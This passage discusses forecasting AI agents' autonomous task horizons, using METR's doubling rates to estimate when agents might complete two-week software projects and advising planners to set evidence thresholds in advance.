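Short extrapolations are the easiest to defend. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible futures and deciding in advance what evidence should change a plan. One example is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, which would call for revising the assumptions behind long timelines. On METR's tasks, a two-week horizon is one doubling beyond a working week. Agents would reach it by December 2026 at the 89-day rate and by April 2027 at the seven-month rate, so a planner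 can start preparing without knowing which rate is right. Before changing the plan, the planner would still have to check whether agents can complete real projects of that length.
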